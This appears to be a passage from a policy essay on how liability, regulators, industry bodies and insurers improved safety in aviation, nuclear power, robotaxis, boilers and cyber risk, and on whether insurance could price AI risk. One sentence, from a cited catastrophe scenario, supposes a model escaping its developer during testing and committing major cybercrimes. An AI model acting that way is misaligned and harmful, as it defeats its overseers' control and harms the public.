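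It suggests that liability would have a large effect on companies whose worst failures would harm strangers and cause more damage than the companies could pay for. But a bond as small as the ones in Texas would have almost no effect. If the company in the earlier $500 billion example could lose only a $250,000 bond, halving its 0.1% yearly chance of disaster would save it an average of $125 a year.

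Even a company that had to pay the full $500 billion would need to know about the danger to guard against it. The companies in these studies were responding to harms that had happened many times before. Drillers knew that unplugged wells can leak, and employers could count the previous year's injuries. By 1998, managers of chemical plants had watched the government send out Superfund bills for more than a decade.

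If a disaster has never happened, managers may put the chance at 0.001% a year when it is really 0.1%. Even with full liability, they would pay at most $2.5 million for a safeguard worth $250 million. Insurance premiums correct this kind of mistake for workplace injuries because insurers have records of past claims, but there are no claims for a harm that has never occurred.

The Bestfoods study gives some reason for optimism. Managers changed how much they spent on preventing pollution because of clean-up bills that might not arrive for decades, so they can respond to distant costs. However, they knew roughly how large those bills would be, and comparable managers facing a new danger would not.

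The findings on financial pressure probably carry over to new dangers more easily, because a company can run short of cash without misjudging a risk. Cutting a precaution against an unprecedented failure is also less likely to attract attention, because the company's safety record usually won't change. By contrast, when an employer neglects machine guards, its injury rate may rise within months and its premiums soon afterwards.

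## Where has safety improved most, and what caused it?

Airlines, like employers, often get a warning before a safety lapse kills anyone. Of the 306 accidents to large commercial jets between 2016 and 2025, 31 were fatal, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Airlines, manufacturers and regulators have spent decades learning from both fatal and non-fatal accidents, and flying is now far safer than it was.

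MIT News' *Study* gives Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's worldwide estimates of a passenger's chance of dying each time they board a flight.

| Years | Chance of dying per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. But single years can still be bad: 394 people died on board airliners in 2025, about twice the five-year average, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. One Air India crash accounted for 241 of those deaths. Boeing left that crash out of its figures because investigators had not yet determined the cause.

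### How aviation learns from its failures

The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires countries to investigate airline accidents in order to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this. It has been independent of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises airlines.

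The airline and the manufacturer supply experts to an investigation, but the board decides what caused the accident. Lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct the investigation. The board publishes its report, so other airlines can learn from the accident.

The aviation industry also learns from near misses. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

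Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety incidents to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The reports also bypass managers who might have stopped a warning from reaching the airline's leaders.

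Somebody still has to act on the information. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then looked at data the FAA already had and found 85 cases in just over three years in which a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close there.

Certification forces manufacturers to deal with some dangers before any accident. A company can't sell a new airliner until it has shown the regulator that the design meets detailed standards. One standard is that each type of failure that would destroy the aircraft must be likely to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. This protects passengers even if the company's managers are too optimistic, as long as the regulator checks the company's assumptions. The FAA leaves much of this checking to manufacturers' own employees, which contributed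 to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Airlines have a strong reason to accept all this, because a crash kills their customers and pilots. Boeing's figures for 2016–2025 show 1,115 deaths on board and 66 elsewhere. After a ValuJet crash in Florida killed all 110 people on board in 1996, the FAA grounded the airline for about three months. Many passengers stayed away after it resumed flying, and in 1997 it merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name.

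Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's maintenance or compare two airlines' tiny crash risks, so their fear is a poor guide to which airline is safer. Because that fear can hurt careful airlines as well as careless ones, careful airlines have a reason to support strict rules for everyone.

### Which of these made flying safer?

Better aircraft clearly helped. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) divides jets into four generations. Over the ten years to 2025, the newest generation had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the generation before it. The first jets had 2.45 per million near the end of their time in wide use.

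One improvement was a system that compares an aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and warns the pilots if they are about to hit something. Fatal accidents in which pilots flew a working plane into the ground or water were 87% less frequent per flight in the generation of jets that introduced this system than in the generation before.

Comparing aircraft generations probably exaggerates the effect of technology. Newer aircraft did more of their flying in later years, when training and air traffic control had also improved, and they tend to belong to richer airlines. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its planes made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025.

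Technology also can't easily explain the differences between countries. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk per boarding in 2018–2022 was 36.5 times as high in the least safe group of countries as in the safest. Weaker regulators, poorer airports and older aircraft could all contribute to the gap.

In 2025, airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may have made them safer, but airlines that were already careful may also have been more likely to seek it.

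The evidence on investigations is mixed as well. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019–2023 as the treaty requires. African countries completed just 19%, and African airlines had the highest accident rate. But the former Soviet countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States completed 81%, more than any other region, and their airlines' accident rate was well above the world average. Comparing regions this way could miss the benefit of investigations, because airlines can learn from other countries' reports.

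In the late 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration set a target of cutting the death rate on scheduled US passenger flights by 80% by 2007. Slides from NEXTOR (2019), a university research group, show that the risk of death per flight fell by 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–1996 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–2015. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because the starting years were unusually bad, with the ValuJet crash and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 both in 1996.

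Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed to aviation's long improvement, because they all changed together. Profit and liability gave airlines a reason to prevent accidents, but airlines with less money tended to have more of them, so those incentives were not always enough. The most plausible explanation is that airlines learned what to fix from shared investigations, and regulators forced the reluctant ones to fix it.

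### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

US nuclear plants became much more reliable after March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They improved even though a nuclear accident mainly endangers people who live near the plant, most of whom have no say in how it operates. Little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island, but the accident cost billions of dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then issued no new operating licences for almost a year, even to companies that had no part in the accident.

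The industry responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant in operation or under construction had joined by the end of 1980. INPO accredits training programmes and tells its members about faults at other plants. Between 1979 and 1988, the number of full-scale control-room simulators for training operators rose from 12 to 71.

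INPO also inspects every plant about every two years, using its own staff and experts from other power companies. The visiting experts take good ideas back to their own plants. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that chief executives receive the findings in person, and that the industry's insurer considers INPO's scores when it sets premiums. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that the executives also see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed annual meeting.

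In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why companies put up with this. An accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Suppose 26 companies would each lose $1 billion after a meltdown at any one plant. A repair that cut the yearly chance of a meltdown by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 million a year to the plant's owner and $25 million a year to the other 25 companies. If the repair cost $5 million a year, the owner would refuse to make it unless the other companies applied pressure.

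In its first fifteen years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems. But it has no legal power to close a plant, and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania it pressed the owner for years with little success. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators there had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left.

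The NRC and INPO have a formal agreement to share data on plant operations and coordinate their inspections. The agreement also lets the NRC keep INPO's reports from the public. Secrecy may make plant staff more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is strict enough.

David and colleagues tested whether nuclear plants improved, using 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. They measured the risk of an unplanned shutdown, which is usually caused by an equipment failure or an operator's mistake. Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a very rapid halt to the nuclear reaction, which puts great stress on the equipment and can lead to further failures.

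Compared with the years before the accident, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991 (95% confidence interval for the second estimate: 44% to 54%). Plants that started with high risks improved most. Some of them had probably been unlucky in the first period, but bad luck at a few plants can't explain why the average for all 47 fell so far.

The study only compares the years before and after, so it can't show how much INPO achieved by itself. The NRC also increased its inspections, demanded more training and kept several plants closed for years in the late 1980s, and operators gained a decade of experience.

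*Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some evidence that regulators made nuclear reactors safer. It finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even after adjusting for many other differences. Closer scrutiny may have caused this, but the owners of delayed plants also had more time to learn from others' mistakes.

William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called INPO a great success, but as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. INPO could be difficult to copy in another industry. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that American reactors were at only 66 sites and belonged to 26 utilities. When INPO began, most utilities also served separate areas, so they could help each other without losing customers, whereas oil companies compete directly.

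### What happened when nuclear plants had to compete?

From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would save money by neglecting safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing the reactors that changed hands with those that didn't, before and after the sales.

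Safety at the sold reactors seemed to improve, and at least did not get worse. The reactors had fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and their workers received less radiation. Earlier research had found that the sold plants increased their output by about 10 percentage points, so they did not become safer by running less.

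Hausman suggests that the new owners took better care of their plants because shutdowns cost them so much. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, which sell for $960,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. Shutting down saves the owner little because nuclear fuel is cheap. Maintenance costing $10 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented eleven days of shutdown a year. A utility with regulated prices could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, so it had less to gain from preventing one.

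Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the malfunction data and corrected what they considered errors in data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, and could not distinguish it from chance when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither side's results support the fear that competition would make the plants more dangerous.

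But the data can't show how the risk of a catastrophe changed. Market prices give an owner a reason to prevent breakdowns, but also to postpone inspections that require a shutdown. In 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of lining. The plant had been running normally, so a count of unplanned shutdowns would not have revealed the danger.

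Hausman also stresses that nuclear companies' liability for a catastrophe is limited, and that the profit motive she describes depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. If the NRC never closed a plant, an owner could keep selling electricity from one with dangerous defects. An owner that expected to close a plant soon would also have less future profit to protect.

### Cruise and Waymo

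Regulators' power to stop a business has also mattered for driverless taxis. Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both carried passengers in San Francisco in 2023.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff did not tell regulators about the dragging when they first discussed the crash. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The lawyers blamed this failure on poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

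California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. Federal fines came to about $2 million, so losing permission to operate was a much larger penalty. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, and it might have closed the business even without the crash.

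Waymo continued to grow. It says its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer that cause serious injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025. A company that drives four times as far will have three times as many crashes even if its crash rate falls by a quarter.

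These figures are good evidence about common crashes but much weaker for rare ones, such as fatal crashes. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, so most of its record comes from slower city streets.

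Waymo's cars have repeatedly had trouble on freeways. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo stopped its freeway service, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles for a software update and resumed the service in July, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

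The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. They could still have been dangerous, since most near misses involve no injuries or collisions either. The people in most danger were construction workers, who had not chosen to ride in a driverless car.

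On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had already fixed the second problem but was still working on the first. Federal regulators are also examining whether an earlier software update failed to keep Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

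A software update can reach every car in a fleet within days, while human drivers have to learn separately. But the cars also share the same mistakes, and the failed repairs show that finding a fault is easier than fixing it. Waymo's good safety record did not prevent the freeway ban. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, the DMV could ban the cars from freeways while letting them continue on city streets, where they make more than half a million trips a week. A regulator may act faster when it doesn't have to close a whole business.

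Waymo's experience does not prove that it was more honest than Cruise, or that honesty saved it. Cruise's worst crash seriously injured someone, while Waymo's freeway incidents injured nobody. The two companies also had different technology and owners.

### Conditions for success

DuPont's pollution with the chemical C8 makes a useful comparison, because almost everything that helped the other industries was missing.

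| | Airlines | US nuclear plants | Driverless taxis | DuPont and C8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How often do people get feedback?** | Often, from minor accidents and incident reports | Often after 1979, from unplanned shutdowns | Constantly, from traffic | Rarely, because illness took years to appear |
| **Can outsiders see a failure?** | Yes, if a plane crashes | Shutdowns, yes. Hidden corrosion, no. | Usually, because bystanders film it | No, for decades |
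| **Who suffers most?** | Passengers and crew | Neighbours, in a major accident | Passengers and other road users | Neighbours |
| **Who investigates?** | Independent government boards | The NRC and INPO | State and federal agencies | Nobody outside the company at first |
| **Can anyone stop operations quickly?** | Yes, the FAA | Yes, the NRC | Yes, the DMV | Not without evidence that DuPont held |

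All three of the other industries have frequent feedback, outside investigation and a regulator that can stop operations, but accidents do not harm customers in every one of them. Nuclear plants improved even though their worst accidents would mostly hurt neighbours, apparently because a shutdown would quickly cost the owner money. Regulators can therefore give a company some of the incentive that airlines get from frightened passengers.

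The evidence that these conditions caused the improvements is mostly correlational. Hausman had a proper comparison group, but she tested the effect of market prices under a strong regulator, not the effect of the regulator itself. Waymo's figures compare its cars with human drivers and don't show why the cars crash less. Looking mainly at successes also leaves out industries that had the same advantages and still failed.

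Japan's nuclear industry had some of the conditions that have improved safety elsewhere. The owner of the Fukushima plant belonged to an international association whose members review each other's plants, and Japan had a regulator with the power to act. But the regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it did not make the owner prepare for a tsunami as large as the one that caused three meltdowns in 2011. Years of ordinary operation had given the plant's staff practice in handling common faults, but no experience with a tsunami of that size.

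A regulator also has to be willing to use its power. The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX until three days after its second crash, when China, the European Union and many other countries had already done so.

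## Can insurers price what companies do not?

An insurer may press a company to be careful even when a regulator is reluctant to use its power, because the insurer would have to pay for an accident. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because the insured company has less to lose. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how the insurer sets its prices.

Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would do $500 million of harm. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve that chance. The table shows how much the safeguard would save the company without insurance and with legally required insurance for the full $500 million. The figures exclude the insurer's overheads and profit.

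| The company's position | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Buys at $1m? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $250,000 | No |
| Insurance, with the same premium for every company | $0 | No |
| Insurance, with a premium that follows the risk | $2.5m | Yes |

In the last row, the company gains as much from the safeguard as society does, because its premium reflects all the harm and not just the $50 million it could lose. The premium is also due every year, so an executive can't count on leaving before the company has to pay. And because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, managers who put the chance of failure at 0.2% would still have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of 1%.

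Besides adjusting premiums, insurers can inspect a factory, require a safeguard, make the company pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover it. An insurer with many clients can also afford research that no client would pay for alone, because the insurer saves money whenever any of them avoids an accident. For example, American car insurers funded an institute, founded in 1959, whose crash tests have shaped car design for decades, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS.

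Trout says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts improve safety more than moral hazard weakens it. That can happen only where companies were taking too little care to begin with. He therefore expects insurers to have the most room to help with rare disasters that harm third parties, and the least where customers already punish careless companies.

Insurance works only if companies expect to pay for the harm they do. The Institute for Law & AI's comments (2025) on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* argue that it is unlikely to work without liability. Even a company that victims can sue may not want insurance. The company in the table would pay $5 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $500,000, so it would buy insurance only if the law required it, as Texas required its oil drillers to buy bonds.

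### Boilers

Nineteenth-century factories ran on steam boilers that few of their owners understood. Workers sometimes put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure, and a British factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. No government inspector checked factory boilers. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives two recorded explosions in the first decade of the century and 483 in the 1860s, when 710 people died. Better records explain part of the increase, but from about 1840 deaths rose faster than the use of steam power.

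After a disastrous explosion in 1854, an association in Manchester began inspecting boilers, and in 1859 a British company added insurance to the inspections. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. American boilers had exploded almost every four days in the 1850s, and many industrialists expected to lose a worker or two, according to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*.

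In its early years, Hartford charged more to insure riskier boilers. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, describes a yearly rate of 1% of the insured amount for a plant running at eighty pounds of pressure, rising to 1.5% at higher pressures. But insurers relied mainly on inspection, on which they spent about half of their premium income. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. Fitch warned that cutting back on inspection could greatly increase an insurer's claims.

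Boilers did become much safer. Explosions killed 259 people in the United States in 1880, by the Hartford company's count, which Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* published in 1881. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* gives a total of 127 deaths in North America from accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels in the ten years to 2001.

Insurers were not the only reason boilers became safer. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* finds that American steamboat boilers became steadily safer from the beginning, and that the government's basic research may have helped more than its rules. Railways mostly left their locomotive boilers uninsured, and Fitch reports that explosions became less common after a federal agency began approving the boilers' design and inspection. In Britain, a minister told Parliament in 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded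 each year, the same rate as in 1871, though Hansard records that he was guessing at the number of boilers. His figure included uninsured boilers, so it doesn't show whether inspection protected the insured ones.

The list of dangerous defects is the strongest evidence for the insurers. An owner who learned of a cracked boiler plate had good reason to repair it before it wrecked the factory. Inspectors could also look for the same cracks and corrosion year after year, which made boilers an unusually easy risk to check.

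### Nuclear power

American utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants in the 1950s without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy insurance but capped their liability. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the coverage. Figures from the Congressional Research Service (2025) show who would pay for harm to the public after an accident.

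| Harm to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500m | American Nuclear Insurers, which collects a yearly premium |
| Next $15bn | The owners of all 95 reactors, up to $158m per reactor |
| Anything more | Neither the insurers nor the reactor owners |

A possible 5% surcharge on the owners brings the total above $16 billion, the figure in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The government protects reactor owners from claims beyond the limit (Congressional Research Service, 2018), so victims of a larger disaster would have to seek the rest of their compensation from the government.

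Reactor owners pay their $15 billion share only after an accident. If an accident caused $5.5 billion of harm, the insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would pay about $53 million for each reactor, including those not involved. This gives power companies another reason to police each other through INPO, the institute they founded after Three Mile Island.

American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and can charge more for a poorly run one. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings broadly agree with the NRC's reports and with INPO's confidential scores. He also describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers were allowing for one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government study at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years, but later analysis of actual incidents supported the insurers' figure.

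This is impressive, but premiums usually include overheads and a margin for uncertainty, so inferring risk from them may overstate the danger insurers expected. The study also appeared two years after Three Mile Island, though *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) dates the accurate pricing to the 1970s.

After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs to settle with the public, and $300 million to the plant's owner for property damage, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. So the property insurers had more to gain from preventing the accident than the liability insurers did. Power companies now insure much of their own property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders.

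The liability cap limits what the insurers can achieve. American Nuclear Insurers pays out no more than $500 million per site over the life of the policy, which Trout notes is not much more, after inflation, than the pool offered in 1957. If a stronger reactor building reduced the harm from the worst possible accident from $100 billion to $20 billion, the liability insurers would save nothing, and the reactor owners would still have to pay their full $15 billion. Insurers therefore have a reason to make accidents less likely, but the public depends on the NRC to limit the harm from the worst ones.

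### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal information. Many of those people sued, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits. This market raised hopes that insurers would make companies more secure (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*).

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Insurers were supposed to learn from past claims which defences worked, and to offer discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. They could also revise their requirements every year, while a single government regulation might take many years.

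Insurers never got the information they needed to price cyber risk. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, and criminals changed their methods as defences improved. Most insurers sent clients long questionnaires instead of testing their systems, and questionnaires can miss important details. For example, a company could truthfully answer that it used two-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers that wanted to look more closely risked losing clients to less demanding competitors.

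Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. This can be profitable without making anyone safer. Suppose two retailers of the same size each pay $100,000 a year for cover against a $1 million attack. The careful one has a 2% chance of an attack each year and the careless one has an 8% chance. The insurer expects to pay $100,000 in claims out of $200,000 in premiums, a loss ratio of 50%, which is in the middle of the 40–60% range that Trout gives as a typical target. The careless retailer could reduce its risk to 2% by spending $30,000 a year. This would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $60,000 a year, but the retailer's premium would stay the same.

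Trout's figures on loss ratios show that insurers have mostly charged enough. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the American cyber insurance market had a loss ratio of 32.4%. Trout treats a ratio below 40% as a sign that insurers are charging too much, so the low figure may reflect high prices more than accurate ones. Insurers had also excluded many catastrophic losses from their policies.

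Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 as ransomware claims surged. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and points out that loss ratios have since returned to their earlier levels. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in claims to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic can't explain how it began.

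Some insurers have made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they provide may stop investigators from recording what went wrong, in case the victims use the findings in court. This reduces what the insurer has to pay but does not make the company safer.

Trout says insurers' practices have improved recently. Insurers now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses and generally require two-factor authentication. CSIS is more critical, saying the market matured without developing a way to verify clients' defences that would let insurers discipline them. Comparing breach rates at insured companies and similar uninsured ones would be a better test of whether insurance improves security than loss ratios, which show only whether premiums covered claims.

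### Would AI insurance be different?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to fail in the same ways. Companies often have no duty to report harm from their AI systems, and the systems change so quickly that old incidents may not help insurers predict new ones. Few insurers employ people who could assess an advanced model, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as driverless-car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. For most other risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests.

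Trout has a financial interest in the question because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he did the research before he joined and the company did not fund it. He accepts that insurers will struggle to compare developers' safeguards. But he argues that even a crude premium discourages companies from doing too much of a risky activity. If a developer had to pay a premium of $1 per user, it would not offer a free service to 50 million people to earn $30 million from advertising.

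The argument works best for harm that grows with the number of users. One of Trout's own examples of a catastrophe is a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it and then commits major cybercrimes. A premium based on the number of users would barely reflect that danger, and it would charge careful and careless developers the same amount if they had the same number of users.

To get more than crude pricing, Trout proposes a law requiring only the few companies that build the most advanced models to each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because captives have little independence and do nothing to solve problems the whole industry shares.

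Trout hopes the developers would respond by forming a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. It could borrow engineers from its members, charge each member according to its risk, and pay for safety research they would all use. If the developers refused, the government could make insurers offer cover jointly, probably at a higher price. Insurers told Trout that the annual premium for a few hundred million dollars of cover might be 6–10% of the maximum payout. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120–200 million a year.

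Such a premium would get managers' attention, and a discount for safer practices could be worth tens of millions of dollars. But $2 billion is only 0.4% of the harm from a $500 billion disaster. A mutual of five developers would also spread losses much less widely than the owners of 95 reactors can, since a $2 billion claim would cost each member $400 million. That would give the developers a strong reason to inspect each other, but they are direct competitors and may not want a rival's engineers to examine their unreleased models. Most nuclear utilities did not have that problem when they founded INPO.

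Trout and his critics, Schwarcz and Wolff, agree that companies should report incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff also acknowledge that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards.

### Which dangers do insurers overlook?

Trout compares how insurers handled several kinds of disaster and concludes that they price uncertain risks fairly well when they know they are covering them, but do badly with risks they have not considered.

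| Risk | What insurers did beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Inspected plants and charged for the risk | The business was profitable |
| Deaths in a pandemic | Life insurers modelled epidemics | They coped fairly well with COVID-19 |
| Business closures in a pandemic | Did not foresee long lockdowns | They suffered heavy losses |
| Terrorism before September 2001 | Usually included it at no extra charge | They lost $32.5bn, then withdrew cover or raised prices |

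The pattern is plausible, but it is easier to sort risks this way after a disaster than before one. Insurers had already seen terrorist attacks cause hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, yet they charged nothing for the risk. They seem to have neglected a rare event, as Kunreuther and Useem found executives do, rather than faced an unknown danger. Many business insurers also thought their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled against them.

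Even when insurers recognise a danger, they may refuse to cover it. After the 2001 attacks, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover. Construction projects and airlines that could not get insurance came to a halt, and the US government stepped in to support the market.

### The retreat from AI

Insurers now recognise AI as a danger, and many are preparing to exclude it. CSIS reports that in 2026 more than 60 American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from new policies, and regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that one version excludes both bodily injury and claims such as defamation, while another excludes those claims but covers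 physical harm.

Many insurers have not used these exclusions yet. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. Another broker, Marsh, has told insurers that if they impose exclusions, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

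Policies written specifically for AI have low limits. CSIS estimates that a client can usually buy at most $25–50 million of cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. The chief executive of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody offers it. Smaller businesses have more choice. The Hartford boiler company, now owned by Munich Re, began selling them AI liability insurance in March 2026.

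Insurers' main worry is that many companies use the same few models. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of an AI failure that would cost $10 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, at a cost of $100 million, and will almost never see more than twenty. If all the businesses use one model that fails everywhere at once, the expected yearly cost is the same, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. At $200 million in premiums a year, collecting $10 billion would take fifty years.

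Some scholars think this problem will pass. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did when it went from almost nothing to $16.5 billion a year in the United States. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that insurers' retreat could itself improve safety if companies adopt better standards to win back their cover. An exclusion removes moral hazard, because the company has to pay for its own accidents. But it doesn't help the company judge the risk or make it worry about harm that exceeds its wealth.

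CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for the largest losses, with layers like those in the Price-Anderson Act. The plan would start with a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the confidential reports that pilots send to NASA, to give insurers data for setting prices. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so they would want a higher return from a developer they considered dangerous.

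A badly designed backstop could make developers less careful. For the $50 billion company in the earlier example, halving the risk of a disaster was worth $25 million a year. If the government promised to cover all losses above $10 billion, the same reduction in risk would be worth only $5 million a year. Trout suggests the government charge developers for this protection according to their risk. That would restore their incentive to be careful, but officials would have to estimate a risk that private insurers have so far declined to price.

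## What does economics predict for AI developers?

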